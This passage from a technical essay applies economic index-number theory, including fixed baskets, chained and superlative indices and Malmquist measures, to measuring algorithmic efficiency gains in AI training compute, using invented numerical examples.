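The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) used to deal with this by moving the base year forward every five years, which improved the figures for recent years but made the earlier ones worse. Whelan calculates that moving from 1990 to 1995 prices would have changed the growth rates of recent years by more than two percentage points. Landefeld and Parker, in *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*, describe such revisions as rewriting economic history. Their example is the fall in output after the Second World War,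 which looked larger than it should have because the BEA valued defence equipment at much later prices. In 1996 the BEA replaced the fixed base with a chained index for its main measures.

An AI efficiency index would have the same problem with revisions. If a statistician published the invented index with a year-0 basket and later moved the base to year 2, the gain for the second link would change from 2.3 to 14.4 without any new measurements.

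### Effective compute in the operations of 2020

The Laspeyres and Paasche gains hold the basket fixed and let compute requirements change, whereas Gerschenkron and Whelan held prices fixed and let quantities change. Effective compute is an output measure like theirs. It values what a developer trains today at the compute requirements of a reference year, just as real GDP values today's output at base-year prices.

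Forecasters often use 2020 as the reference year. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates "2020 training computation requirements" for transformative AI. Epoch AI explains this as the compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), needed to train such a system with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy also measures compute in operations with 2020 algorithms. In his example, one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. His median guess for AI that can do essentially all cognitive work is $10^{36}$ operations with 2020 algorithms. The report also has a second fixed base, since it weights cognitive tasks by their economic value in 2020.

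Software quality is a single number in Davidson's model, so a 2025 operation is worth the same number of 2020 operations for every skill. If multipliers differ between skills, this conversion rate depends on which skills the developer trains. In the invented example, 100 units of compute in year 2 are worth 800 year-0 units if they all go to text, 10,000 if they all go to reasoning, and 6,160 with the developer's actual split.

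The cost columns of the three-basket table therefore show the growth of effective compute. In year-0 units, the developer's effective compute rises from 100 to 580 to 6,160 with no change in physical compute. This 61.6-fold growth is exactly the Paasche gain. In year-2 units, effective compute rises from 10.25 to 29.1 to 100, a 9.8-fold growth that equals the Laspeyres gain. Measuring effective compute in an early year's operations gives the higher figure for the same reason that 1970 prices give the US economy 37% growth.

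Measuring effective compute in an early year's operations also tends to make progress appear to accelerate. Suppose the developer whose compute needs fall twofold a year for text and tenfold a year for reasoning always splits compute evenly between the two. Measured in first-year operations, 100 units of compute are worth 100 in the first year, 600 in the second, 5,200 in the third and 50,400 in the fourth. The yearly growth factors are 6, 8.7 and 9.7. The fixed basket showed slowing progress at the same steady rates. Both trends appear without any change in the pace of research, so a curve of effective compute in 2020 operations that bends upward is weak evidence that algorithmic progress has accelerated.

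A forecast such as Cotra's can still use 2020 operations as its unit. The forecaster compares a requirement with the compute available, and if both are in the same unit, the choice of year mostly cancels. The forecast can go wrong if the efficiency gain is measured on a different skill than the one the requirement depends on. Suppose transformative AI would take $10^{36}$ operations with the old methods and depends mainly on agentic work. With the example's agentic multiplier of 50, the requirement has fallen to $2 \times 10^{34}$. A forecaster who used the text multiplier of 8, perhaps because text prediction has better data, would put it at $1.25 \times 10^{35}$, about six times too high.

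Whelan raises a more basic objection to old units. Valuing output at a distant year's prices describes a situation that could never have arisen, because people bought so much computing power only after its price had fallen. The objection applies fully to the invented developer, who had 100 units of compute in year 0 and could not have used 6,160.

Fenoaltea argues that the Gerschenkron effect is bad measurement. For example, hunters might catch 100 beavers worth $2 each and 200 deer worth $1 each, then learn to catch beavers in half the time. The same workers now catch 200 beavers, worth $1 each, and as many deer as before. Total output has risen by a half at the old prices and by a third at the new ones. Fenoaltea says real output hasn't risen at all, because the catch is still worth $400 and takes the same labour. This seems right as a warning against reading effective compute as economic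 value, since a 61.6-fold rise doesn't make the models worth 61.6 times as much. But it has little bearing on an efficiency index, which is supposed to measure how many more beavers the same workers can catch.

### A new paradigm in old units

The choice of reference year matters most if researchers discover a new way of building AI. Suppose the old and new paradigms perform equally well at $10^{26}$ operations, but doubling the compute under the new one improves performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase does under the old one. Researchers then make the new methods ten times more efficient, so a run of $10^{26}$ operations does what used to take $10^{27}$.

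In the new paradigm's own units, the gain is a factor of 10. To find the gain in old units, note that a factor of 10 is about 3.3 doublings, and each doubling is worth a factor of 1,000. In general,

$$m_{\text{old}} = m_{\text{new}}^{\log_2 1000} \approx m_{\text{new}}^{10},$$

so the old paradigm would need about $10^{36}$ operations to match the new run. One improvement counts as ten orders of magnitude in old units and as one order of magnitude in new ones.

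Both figures are correct but have different uses. The old-unit figure shows how far the new system is ahead of anything the old methods could produce. If effective compute had been growing 10- to 30-fold a year, as the estimates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* imply, ten orders of magnitude would be seven to ten years of progress at the old pace. A forecaster who plotted only the new-unit figure would miss this jump and see an unremarkable tenfold gain. But a developer planning the next training run would want the new-unit figure, because it measures how much compute they have saved.

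The factor of 1,000 is an illustrative assumption, and nobody has shown that such a paradigm exists. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers is a milder case, where the size of the gain also depends on which design is the reference.

Old methods may also have been unable to do some things with any amount of compute, in which case the gain in old units is infinite. Davidson's framework rules this out by assuming that some amount of compute would have been enough to reach human-level AI with 2020 ideas, and that developers get there by improving the current paradigm instead of replacing it. Under those assumptions, 2020 operations are a usable unit. They would fail if new methods could do things that the old ones could not do at any scale, which is when a measure of progress would be most interesting.

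### The case for keeping one basket

A fixed basket still has advantages, and the oldest is that its meaning doesn't change. Diewert traces the method to William Fleetwood, a bishop who in 1707 compared an Oxford student's cost of living with that of a student in 1460 by pricing 5 quarters of wheat, 4 hogsheads of beer and 6 yards of cloth at both dates. In 1780 Massachusetts used a basket of corn, beef, wool and leather to protect soldiers' pay from inflation. Soldiers could check the calculation against market prices. The IMF (International Monetary Fund) gives ease of explanation as a reason many statisticians still prefer fixed baskets.

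A rule about AI would benefit in the same way. In the invented example, a training threshold of $10^{26}$ operations would fall after two years to about $10^{25}$ with the year-0 basket and to $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ with the year-2 basket. If the rule names its basket in advance, developers can work out how the threshold will change, and nobody can move it by arguing for new weights.

A Laspeyres index is also easy to reproduce. It needs weights for only one year, and after that anyone who knows the compute requirements can update it. A Paasche index needs new weights every year, which is a serious drawback when developers publish so little about how they divide their training compute.

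With a fixed base, the cost changes for each skill also sum to the total change. The cost of the year-0 basket fell by 89.75 units by year 2, with 70 units coming from text, 14.85 from reasoning and 4.9 from agentic work. Landefeld and Parker note that this property helps users check the figures and see what contributed to a change. A chained index lacks it, and the San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* warns that the chained components of real GDP don't generally sum to the total.

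Finally, a fixed basket allows a direct comparison between any two dates. With the year-1 basket, the gain is 5.8 from year 0 to year 1 and 3.44 from year 1 to year 2. Their product is 19.9, the same gain as comparing year 0 with year 2 directly. The index also can't drift. If compute requirements rose back to their old levels, perhaps because developers lost access to some valuable training data, the index would return to its starting value, because the same basket with the same requirements always takes the same total compute.

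That holds only while the basket stays the same, and a series of Paasche gains uses a new basket every year. The Paasche gain from year 0 to year 1 is 5.8. Suppose no requirement changed the next year, but the developer still moved to the year-2 weights. The Paasche gain since year 0 would fall to 5.6, as if algorithms had become slightly worse. Landefeld and Parker describe the same fault in an older US price measure, which could fall while every price was rising if buyers shifted towards goods with relatively low price indices.

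### Which year to pick

Joseph Lowe, who developed the fixed basket in detail in 1823, thought people's habits changed so slowly that a basket would stay accurate enough for five years. Five years is far too long for AI. The invented developer's text share falls from 80% to 20% in two years. Real shares are unknown, but reasoning training went from a minor part of the field to a central one in about the same time.

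The base year should probably depend on the index's purpose. To measure how little compute others now need to reproduce an old model, an analyst should use the basket from that model's date. Today's basket is the right one for measuring how far today's models are beyond the reach of older methods. The midpoint is a reasonable compromise for describing a whole period, and Landefeld and Parker use midpoints when they break down the growth of past expansions. They add that the middle year can be a poor choice if it was unusual, such as a recession year. The equivalent for AI might be a year in which one pretraining run took up most of a developer's compute.

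A report can also publish two figures without combining them. Gerschenkron did this with the machinery indices, which stood at 1,542 and 198 in 1939, with 1899 set to 100. He saw no meaning in the square root of their product, about 553, and argued that the gap between the two indices should be "accepted and taken into account rather than disguised".

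## Substitution bias and formulas that use both dates

Many price statisticians now regard the square root of the product of Gerschenkron's two indices as one of the best index formulas available, though he saw no meaning in it. The economic argument for it starts by asking how much less compute a developer needs to do equally well if it is free to change its mix of skills as some come to need less compute. Neither basket's index measures this saving.

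### The least compute for equal value

The Russian economist Konüs worked out the theory for household budgets in 1924, and Diewert (2021) gives a modern version in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory*. A household ranks combinations of goods by how much it values them and buys the cheapest combination that reaches its standard of living. The true index, or Konüs index, compares the least cost of reaching that standard at the new prices with the least cost of reaching it at the old prices.

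For an AI developer, let $f(q)$ be the value of having amounts $q$ of each skill. (Value might mean revenue, usefulness for research or anything else the developer cares about.) Let $C(u, c)$ be the least compute that yields value $u$ when the compute requirements are $c$. The true gain from year 0 to year $t$ is

$$G_K(u) = \frac{C(u, c^0)}{C(u, c^t)}.$$

Nobody can observe $f$, but the Laspeyres and Paasche gains put limits on the true gain. By assumption, the developer wasted no compute in year 0, so it used the least compute that could produce the value it got. In year $t$ it could get the same value from the same basket, though another mix might need less compute. The compute the old basket needs in year $t$ is therefore the most the developer would need, so the true gain is at least as large as the Laspeyres gain.

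With year-0 methods, the developer could have matched the value it got in year $t$ by obtaining the same basket, but a mix with less of the skills that had high requirements in year 0 might have done equally well. The Paasche gain applies year-0 requirements to the year-$t$ basket and ignores this substitution, so the true gain is at most as large as the Paasche gain. In both cases, substitution bias is the gap between the basket figure and the true gain.

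These two true gains refer to different levels of value. They coincide if preferences are homothetic, which for this purpose means that doubling the amount of every skill doubles the value. The least compute is then $u$ times the compute needed for one unit of value, $u$ cancels from the ratio, and

$$G_L \le G_K \le G_P.$$

In the three-skill example, this puts the developer's true gain between 9.8 and 61.6, provided the developer's preferences were the same in both years.

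Homothetic preferences are a strong assumption. They imply that a developer whose compute grew tenfold, with no change in methods, would keep dividing it across skills in the same proportions. Diewert notes that evidence on household spending contradicts the assumption. Konüs proved a weaker result that doesn't need it. At least one mix between the old and new purchases has a value at which the true gain lies between Laspeyres and Paasche.

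The assumption that developers waste nothing is also doubtful. Diewert (2024), in *The Ottawa Group After 30 Years*, grants that the economic approach makes very strong assumptions and that many price statisticians are understandably sceptical. Part of the defence is that people do buy more of a product when it goes on sale, a response that the other approaches to index numbers ignore. An AI developer probably also moves toward what has become cheap, though it learns which mix is cheap through expensive trial and error.

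Households stock up when a storable product is on sale, so Diewert thinks a true index makes little sense over very short periods. A pretrained model is also a kind of stock. A developer might spend the spring on one large pretraining run and the rest of the year on reinforcement learning that builds on it. Quarterly weights would then shift from text prediction to reasoning even though what the developer wants hasn't changed.

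### Two ways to average

If both baskets are equally defensible and someone needs a single number, the natural step is to average the two gains. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, reject the arithmetic mean because it fails the time reversal test, which requires the result measured from year 2 back to year 0 to be the reciprocal of the forward result. The arithmetic mean of 9.8 and 61.6 is 35.7. Measured backwards, the two gains are 1/61.6 and 1/9.8, and their mean is about 0.059, which implies a forward gain of only 16.8.

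The geometric mean passes the test. It is called the Fisher index, after the economist Irving Fisher:

$$G_F = \sqrt{G_L\,G_P}.$$

In the example, the Fisher index is 24.5. According to Diewert and Shimizu, it is the only homogeneous symmetric average of the Laspeyres and Paasche indices that passes the time reversal test.

The Törnqvist formula averages the weights instead of the results:

$$\ln G_T = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_i^0 + s_i^t\right) \ln m_i.$$

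The developer's average weights over years 0 and 2 are 50% for text, 27.5% for reasoning and 22.5% for agentic work. With multipliers of 8, 100 and 50, the gain is 24.2.

The statistician Henri Theil justified this formula with a thought experiment about random draws, which can be adapted to AI compute. Suppose we pick an operation at random from those used in year 0 and record the logarithm of the multiplier for the skill it served. On average, the result is the year-0 weighted mean of the logarithms. Picking an operation from year $t$ instead gives the year-$t$ weighted mean. We have no reason to favor either year, so we average the two means.

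### Why these formulas and not others

Many other formulas also treat the two dates evenly. Diewert's *Exact and superlative index numbers* (1976) gave an economic reason to prefer some of them. A formula is exact for a cost function if it gives the true gain whenever a buyer with that cost function minimises cost. A cost function is flexible if its parameters can be set to match the level, slope and curvature of any smooth cost function at a chosen point. An index is superlative if it is exact for a flexible cost function, as both Fisher and Törnqvist are.

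The Fisher index is practical because computing it requires only the multipliers and the weights at two dates, not estimates of the parameters of the cost function behind it. That function has $N(N+1)/2$ parameters for $N$ skills, so 6 for three skills and 210 for twenty.

The Törnqvist index is the easiest way to see how this can work. Suppose the logarithm of the least compute is a quadratic function of the logarithms of the requirements (economists call this a translog function). A quadratic function's change between two points equals the distance between them multiplied by the average of the slopes at the two ends. Similarly, the distance a steadily accelerating car covers equals its travel time multiplied by the average of its first and last speeds. The slope for each skill is its weight. If reasoning takes 30% of the compute, for example, a 1% rise in its requirement raises the total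 by about 0.3%. So we get the exact change by averaging each skill's weights at the two dates, multiplying that average by the logarithm of the skill's multiplier, and adding up the results over skills.

An advantage of the Törnqvist result over the Fisher result is that it doesn't require homothetic preferences. It recovers the true gain at the geometric mean of the two dates' levels of value.

Matching at one point guarantees little far from it. Diewert shows that Fisher, Törnqvist and similar indices agree to the second order when prices and quantities barely change, and says they usually stay close in annual data. But statisticians generally don't know how large the region is where the assumed cost function behaves sensibly, and the indices may no longer be exact after large changes. The multipliers of AI skills are far larger than the changes in an ordinary consumer price index.

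### Multipliers of 4 and 100

In the opening example, the compute requirement falls 4-fold for skill A and 100-fold for skill B, and the developer initially uses 1,000 units of compute on each. The true gain depends on how readily the developer substitutes one skill for the other, which is usually measured by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If the compute required for B falls by 1% relative to that for A, the developer raises the amount of B relative to A by about $\sigma$%. At $\sigma = 0$ the developer always keeps the same proportions, and at a high $\sigma$ it treats the skills as nearly interchangeable.

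If $\sigma$ is the same for every pair of skills and at every set of requirements, the true gain is

$$G_K = \left[\sum_i s_i^0\, m_i^{\,\sigma-1}\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)},$$

and at $\sigma = 1$ it is the geometric mean of the multipliers with year-0 weights. The results for four elasticities are:

| Elasticity | Later weight on B | Laspeyres | True gain | Paasche | Törnqvist | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
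| 0 | 4% | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 9.5 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 7.7 | 11.1 | 20 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 50% | 7.7 | 20 | 52 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 96% | 7.7 | 52 | 96 | 42 | 27 |

The Laspeyres gain stays at 7.7 because it uses no information about what the developer does later. At an elasticity of 0.5, the two superlative formulas are fairly close to the true gain. At an elasticity of 2, they differ by more than half, and the Fisher gain is only about half the true gain.

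Repeating the old purchases would take 260 units. At an elasticity of 0.5, the developer can get the same value from 180 units by buying 40% less A and three times as much B. At an elasticity of 2, it needs only 38.5 units, by buying over 99% less A and 3.7 times as much B. This last case seems extreme for broad skills, because a model that can barely read is unlikely to be useful however well it reasons. It is more plausible for two narrow skills that serve the same customers.

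At an elasticity of 2, Törnqvist understates the gain because B's weight doesn't rise in a straight line. The formula uses 73%, the average of B's starting weight of 50% and ending weight of 96%. But if the requirements fall at steady rates, B already has 83% of the compute halfway through, and its average weight over the whole period is about 80%. As the elasticity rises, the true gain approaches 100, but Fisher can't exceed about 28. This is because the Paasche gain can't exceed the largest multiplier, 100, which limits Fisher to the square root of 7.7 × 100. The Törnqvist gain can't exceed 45.

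Both formulas belong to a larger family. For any number $r$ other than zero, the gain

$$G_r = \left[\sum_i s_i^0\, m_i^{-r/2}\right]^{-1/r} \left[\sum_i s_i^t\, m_i^{\,r/2}\right]^{1/r}$$

is superlative by the 1976 definition. Fisher is the case $r = 2$, and the formula tends to Törnqvist as $r$ approaches zero. In the last row of the table, $r = -1$ would give exactly 52. When $r$ is very large, the result tends to 20, the square root of the smallest multiplier times the largest, and the weights no longer matter at all. Hill (2006), in *Superlative index numbers*, showed that the formulas lose their flexibility in that limit, and Diewert recommends keeping $r$ small. That advice still allows 27, 42 and 52.

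So a superlative index offers little assurance of accuracy when one skill improves 25 times as much as another. The Fisher and Törnqvist gains in the earlier three-skill example are almost the same, at 24.5 and 24.2, but this doesn't show that either is accurate, because they could both be wrong by a similar amount.

The problem nearly disappears when changes are small. If the multipliers are 1.2 and 1.6 and the elasticity is again 2, the true gain is 1.400. Laspeyres gives 1.371 and Paasche 1.429, while Fisher and Törnqvist both give 1.400.

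A statistician who knew the elasticity could avoid the choice by using the formula for the true gain, which needs weights from only one date. Lloyd and Moulton derived it independently, and Diewert describes how Shapiro and Wilcox tried it on US consumer prices from 1986 to 1995. They found that an elasticity of 0.7 came closest to reproducing a Törnqvist index. There seems to be no such estimate for AI skills. In the three-skill example, with year-0 weights, the true gain would be 10.8 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 23.9 at 2, so a guess isn't good enough. Diewert also warns that users may not accept an official index as objective if it rests on an uncertain elasticity.

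### Which way the weights move

The elasticity also determines what happens to the weights. With a constant elasticity,

$$\frac{s_B^t / s_A^t}{s_B^0 / s_A^0} = \left(\frac{m_B}{m_A}\right)^{\sigma-1}.$$

When $\sigma$ is above 1, the skills are substitutes in this sense, and compute shifts toward the skill that has improved faster. When $\sigma$ is below 1, they are complements. The developer still chooses relatively more of the faster-improving skill, but not enough to offset its lower compute requirement, so the slower-improving skill takes a growing share of the compute. In the example, B's compute requirement falls 25-fold relative to A's. The ratio of compute used for B to compute used for A then rises 25-fold at an elasticity of 2 and falls 5-fold at 0.5.

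Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, apply the same rule to AI capital and labour. Cheaper AI raises its share of income if the two are good substitutes and lowers it if they are complements. They stress that the observed response can understate the eventual one, because firms have to reorganise before they can make good use of AI. They also point to "weak links", tasks that hold back all production, so AI can become much cheaper at other tasks and still add little to output. Similarly, an agent might reason very well but be unable to operate a web browser reliably. Most of the next year's training might then go into browsing, and the overall gain would depend mainly on the multiplier for browsing.

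Whether AI skills are substitutes or complements probably depends on the buyer. A developer who wants a higher average over many benchmarks can make up for a weak score on one with a strong score on another, so the skills are substitutes. They are complements for a customer who wants an agent to finish a long job, which requires several skills together. Epoch AI notes that programming and mathematics are natural targets for reinforcement learning, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If those tasks complement programming and mathematics, they will take up a growing share of training compute, and an index with old weights will overstate the gain available from the next round of progress.

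One can try to estimate an elasticity from the weights. In the invented example, the weight on reasoning relative to text rises from 15/80 to 40/20 while reasoning becomes 12.5 times cheaper relative to text, which implies an elasticity of about 1.9. For text and agentic work, the elasticity is 2.9. For reasoning and agentic work, it is −0.6, which a constant-elasticity formula doesn't allow, because reasoning became cheaper relative to agentic work and yet its relative use fell. Either those two skills complement each other in a way that the simple formula can't represent, or the developer's preferences changed. Weights from two dates aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

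### One run, many skills

So far we have assumed that the developer trains each skill separately, but a real training run produces them together. There is no clear way to divide the run's compute among the skills, just as there is no clear way to divide a sheep's hay between its wool and its meat.

Separate accounts for each stage of training wouldn't solve the problem, because a single stage serves many skills. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants, and pretraining contributes to all of these skills.

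Imagine a run with 70 units of pretraining, 20 of reinforcement learning on science and maths, and 10 on agentic tasks. Only the last 30 units have a fairly clear purpose. With the example's two-year multipliers of 8, 100 and 50, the Laspeyres gain depends heavily on who gets the 70:

| How to assign pretraining | Text | Reasoning | Agentic work | Laspeyres gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to text | 70% | 20% | 10% | 10.9 |
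| Evenly to all three | 23% | 43% | 33% | 24.9 |
| In proportion to reinforcement learning | 0% | 67% | 33% | 75 |

These are accounting conventions, so better records of the run would not make one of them correct. The objection is therefore a serious problem for any index presented as using "the" compute shares of a training run.

Developers can choose which skills to favor by changing the mix of pretraining text or by giving more reinforcement learning to one kind of task than to another. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports Kaplan's argument that a cap on pretraining alone would lead labs to scale up reinforcement learning. This would be substitution in the economist's sense, because developers would rely more on one route to capability when another became harder.

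Because developers have this choice, they could in principle measure the extra compute needed to raise one skill slightly while the others stay where they are, and use those measurements in place of prices. But this would take many additional training runs, and multiplying each measurement by the amount produced and adding the results wouldn't generally give the compute of the whole run.

Another reply is that users buy inference one task at a time, so their spending could supply the weights. This market has plenty of data. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) assembles 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. One of its sources is OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, whose archived records also include usage shares.

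These are prices per token, though, and each model's price per token is the same for every task. To get a price per task, Zhu multiplies the token price by the number of output tokens a model needs for a fixed set of tests. The token counts come from one round of measurement in July or August 2026, and Zhu applies them to all earlier months. Zhu can't establish from these data that the quality-adjusted price per task fell at all. Posted prices also leave out discounts for large customers.

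Even perfect data on inference would measure something different from training shares. Users may spend heavily on summarising documents, a skill that needed hardly any training of its own. Their spending is a sensible source of weights for an index of what AI progress is worth to users, but it is a poor substitute for the developer's own marginal costs in an index of what it costs to train the next model.

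### Compute for a whole skill profile

It is also possible to give up on weights and compare the compute needed for all the skills at once. Let $y$ be a skill profile, a list of levels such as a given loss, a score on a maths benchmark and a time horizon. Let $J^0(y)$ and $J^t(y)$ be the least compute that trains a system to the whole profile with year-0 and year-$t$ methods. The two natural measures of the gain are

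$$G^0 = \frac{J^0(y^0)}{J^t(y^0)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad G^t = \frac{J^0(y^t)}{J^t(y^t)},$$

where the first uses the profile of the base date and the second that of the current date. They resemble Laspeyres and Paasche but contain no shares.

The idea goes back to an index that Sten Malmquist proposed for consumption in 1953. Caves, Christensen and Diewert (1982) extended it to production in *The Economic Theory of Index Numbers*, and allowed for progress that favours some outputs over others. Their general version allows many inputs and outputs, and measures how far one must scale them up or down to reach the limit of what a period's methods can do. With compute as the only input, the part of the index that measures improvements in methods reduces to the ratios above. In *Biased Technical Change and the Malmquist Productivity Index*, Färe, Grifell-Tatjé and colleagues list as advantages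 that the index needs no prices and doesn't assume that producers minimise cost or maximise profit. Both are useful when developers keep their accounts private and have different aims.

Requirements for single skills put limits on these gains. A system with the whole profile needs at least as much compute as its most demanding skill would need alone. It needs at most the sum over skills, because a developer could train a separate specialist for each one and send every task to the right specialist. (This assumes that a set of specialists counts as having the profile.)

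Suppose that in a base-date profile, each of two skills alone needs 1,000 units with old methods, while with new methods the first needs 250 and the second 10. The joint requirement falls from between 1,000 and 2,000 units to between 250 and 260, so the gain is between 3.8 and 8. If a current-date profile instead has skills that each need 100 units alone now, and needed 400 and 10,000 with old methods, the gain is between 50 and 104. Joint production makes each gain uncertain by a factor of about two, but switching from the old profile to the new one changes the gain by a factor of at least six, so with two skills the choice of date matters more. With many skills, the range for each gain would be wider, because the sum of the requirements could be many times the largest one.

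At the fully joint extreme, where one run produces both skills for the compute of the more demanding one, the gains are exactly 4 and 100. Färe and colleagues take the geometric mean of the two gains, here 20, and split it into magnitude and bias. The magnitude is 4, the gain at the base profile. The bias is 5, the square root of 100/4, and measures how much progress favoured the newer mix of skills. If methods improved equally for every profile, the bias would be 1 and the choice of date wouldn't matter.

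One measure can even show progress while the other shows decline. New methods might make training agents much more efficient while making it harder to reach an older model's level in creative writing, in which case $G^t$ would be above 1 and $G^0$ below it. Färe and colleagues mention many such cases among Spanish savings banks, and similar results for Norwegian ferries.

Joint production doesn't rule out the Törnqvist formula. Caves and colleagues proved that for translog production, Törnqvist indices of outputs and inputs equal the mean of two Malmquist indices, and that the same holds for productivity after a correction for scale. But the weights have to come from prices or marginal costs for the skills, not from an arbitrary division of the training run.

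O'Donnell (2009) criticises the Malmquist productivity index as "incomplete" because it can't always be written as an index of total output divided by an index of total input. This matters for measuring efficiency as a capability score divided by training compute, but much less for the ratios $G^0$ and $G^t$, which make sense as compute savings for a stated profile.

$G^0$ is much easier to measure than $G^t$, since a developer can try to match an old model's profile with current methods. The nanochat run that equals GPT-2 on CORE nearly does this, but it matches GPT-2's average over a set of tasks and may do worse on some of them. Measuring $G^t$ directly would require training a current model with old methods, which for a leading model could take more compute than anyone has.

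## Chaining the index and checking it for drift

The Fisher and Törnqvist formulas agree closely when changes are small but can differ widely when changes are large. A chained index therefore replaces one large comparison with several smaller ones. Chaining can bring the result much closer to the true gain, but it can also make the result much worse if requirements or weights fluctuate between the end dates.

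### From short links to a continuous index

In the 1920s the French economist François Divisia worked out what an index becomes as its links shrink towards zero. For an AI developer, start from the total compute $X = \sum_i c_i q_i$, where $c_i$ is the requirement of skill $i$ and $q_i$ the amount the developer buys. Over a very short interval the total changes because requirements change and because amounts change:

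$$dX = \sum_i q_i\,dc_i + \sum_i c_i\,dq_i.$$

The weight of skill $i$ is $s_i = c_i q_i / X$, so dividing by $X$ gives

$$d\ln X = \sum_i s_i\,d\ln c_i + \sum_i s_i\,d\ln q_i.$$

The first sum is the effect of the requirements. The efficiency gain is that sum with its sign reversed, and since a multiplier rises exactly as its requirement falls,

$$d\ln G = \sum_i s_i\,d\ln m_i.$$

Suppose text prediction has 60% of the compute and improves by 2% in a month, while reasoning has 40% and improves by 5%. The overall gain for the month is then about 1.2% plus 2%, or 3.2%. Next month's calculation uses next month's weights. Adding up all the small changes from date 0 to date $T$ gives the Divisia index:

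$$\ln G = \int_0^T \sum_i s_i(t)\,\frac{d\ln m_i}{dt}\,dt.$$

Nobody can observe weights at every moment, so in practice statisticians have to work with a limited number of dates. The chained Törnqvist index replaces the moving weight within each link by the average of its values at the two ends:

$$\ln G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_i^{t-1} + s_i^{t}\right)\ln m_i^{t-1,t}.$$

This is exact if, within each link, the weights and the logarithms of the multipliers all change at steady rates.

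Oulton (2007), in *Chain Indices of the Cost of Living and the Path-Dependence Problem*, points out that a Divisia index gives the same result whether its components are combined in stages or all at once. For example, a statistician can combine apples and oranges into fruit, and lamb and beef into meat, before combining fruit and meat into food. An AI index could likewise combine maths and science into a reasoning index before adding the other skills.

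### The running example, link by link

For the three-skill developer, whose split of compute moved from 80/15/5 to 50/35/15 to 20/40/40, the chained Törnqvist index needs the average weights for each link:

| | Average weight, first link | Multiplier, first link | Average weight, second link | Multiplier, second link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | 65% | 4 | 35% | 2 |
| Reasoning | 25% | 10 | 37.5% | 10 |
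| Agentic work | 10% | 2 | 27.5% | 25 |

The first link gives $4^{0.65} \times 10^{0.25} \times 2^{0.10}$, or about 4.7. The second gives $2^{0.35} \times 10^{0.375} \times 25^{0.275}$, or about 7.3. The product of the unrounded links is 34.4, while the direct comparison of year 0 with year 2 gave 24.2.

Chaining raises the gain for the other formulas too:

| Formula | Direct | Chained |
|---|---|---|
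| Laspeyres | 9.8 | 14.3 |
| Törnqvist | 24.2 | 34.4 |
| Fisher | 24.5 | 34.6 |
| Paasche | 61.6 | 83.5 |

For the Törnqvist formula, we can trace the difference to individual skills. Subtracting the logarithm of the direct gain from that of the chained gain leaves

$$\ln\frac{G_{\text{chained}}}{G_{\text{direct}}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left[(s_i^1 - s_i^2)\ln m_i^{0,1} + (s_i^1 - s_i^0)\ln m_i^{1,2}\right].$$

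Reasoning contributes 0.17, text 0.10 and agentic work 0.07. Reasoning improved tenfold in each year, but its weight rose mostly in the first, so its average weight over the two links was about 31%, compared with 27.5% in the direct formula, which ignores year 1. Text had its larger multiplier while its weight was still high. Agentic work made nearly all of its progress in the second year, after its weight had begun to rise.

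The chained figure therefore uses information that the direct figure leaves out. That information only helps if the weights moved in response to the requirements, so 34.4 isn't necessarily the true gain.

### When more links help

The best case for chaining is a developer with stable, homothetic preferences whose requirements fall steadily. Take the two skills with multipliers of 4 and 100, an even split at the start and an elasticity of substitution of 2. The true gain is 52. Dividing the period into equal links gives:

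| Number of links | Laspeyres | Fisher | Törnqvist | Paasche |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 27 | 42 | 96 |
| 2 | 20 | 41 | 49.6 | 84 |
| 4 | 34 | 49 | 51.4 | 70 |

With four links, the Törnqvist index is almost exactly right and the Fisher index is close. The ratio between the Laspeyres and Paasche indices also falls from 12.5 to 2.1.

Irving Fisher wrote in 1911 that comparing two recent years through a distant base year is like comparing two men's heights by measuring each from the floor instead of standing them back to back.

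In the three-skill example, chaining hardly narrows the range. The Paasche gain is 6.3 times the Laspeyres gain in the direct comparison and 5.8 times in the chained one. Two links are too few when one skill improves 25-fold in a single year. More dates might help, but only if someone measured the requirements and weights at those dates.

### The same endpoints by another route

Suppose the two years of research had happened in the opposite order. The multipliers for text, reasoning and agentic work are 2, 10 and 25 in the first year and 4, 10 and 2 in the second. The weights at all three dates are unchanged. The developer starts and finishes with the same methods and the same split of compute as before, so the direct Törnqvist gain is still 24.2.

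The chained gain drops to 17.9, with a first link of 3.9 and a second of 4.7. The 25-fold improvement in agentic work comes while agentic work has an average weight of only 10%, and the index never counts that improvement more heavily later. Two developers could end up in identical positions with chained gains that differ by a factor of 1.9.

This is path dependence, and it comes from the Divisia index itself, which adds up changes along a route, so short links alone don't remove it. *Divisia index numbers* (Hulten, 1973) is the standard reference on when the route doesn't matter. As Oulton explains the result, the weights must depend only on prices. The weights are then the slopes of some function of the prices, and adding up the weighted price changes gives the same total along every route, just as a hiker's net climb depends only on where the walk starts and ends. For an AI developer,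 this means the compute requirements alone would determine the weights. Any remaining difference between two routes, such as 34.4 against 17.9, would then come from links that were too long.

For households, that condition holds only if preferences are homothetic, which they are not. In Oulton's example, the weight on food depends on how rich people are as well as on prices. A Saxon worker's family in 1857 spent about 62% of its income on food, and a modern British household spends about 15%. If food prices rise by 20%, a household that spends 60% of its budget on food needs up to 12% more income to live as well as before, and the modern household needs at most 3%.

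The condition is probably even less true of AI developers. Their training compute grows far faster than any household's income, and their methods are also improving. A developer with little compute may use nearly all of it for basic language ability and add agentic training only when it has more. Its index weights would then shift even if the compute requirements for all skills fell by the same factor.

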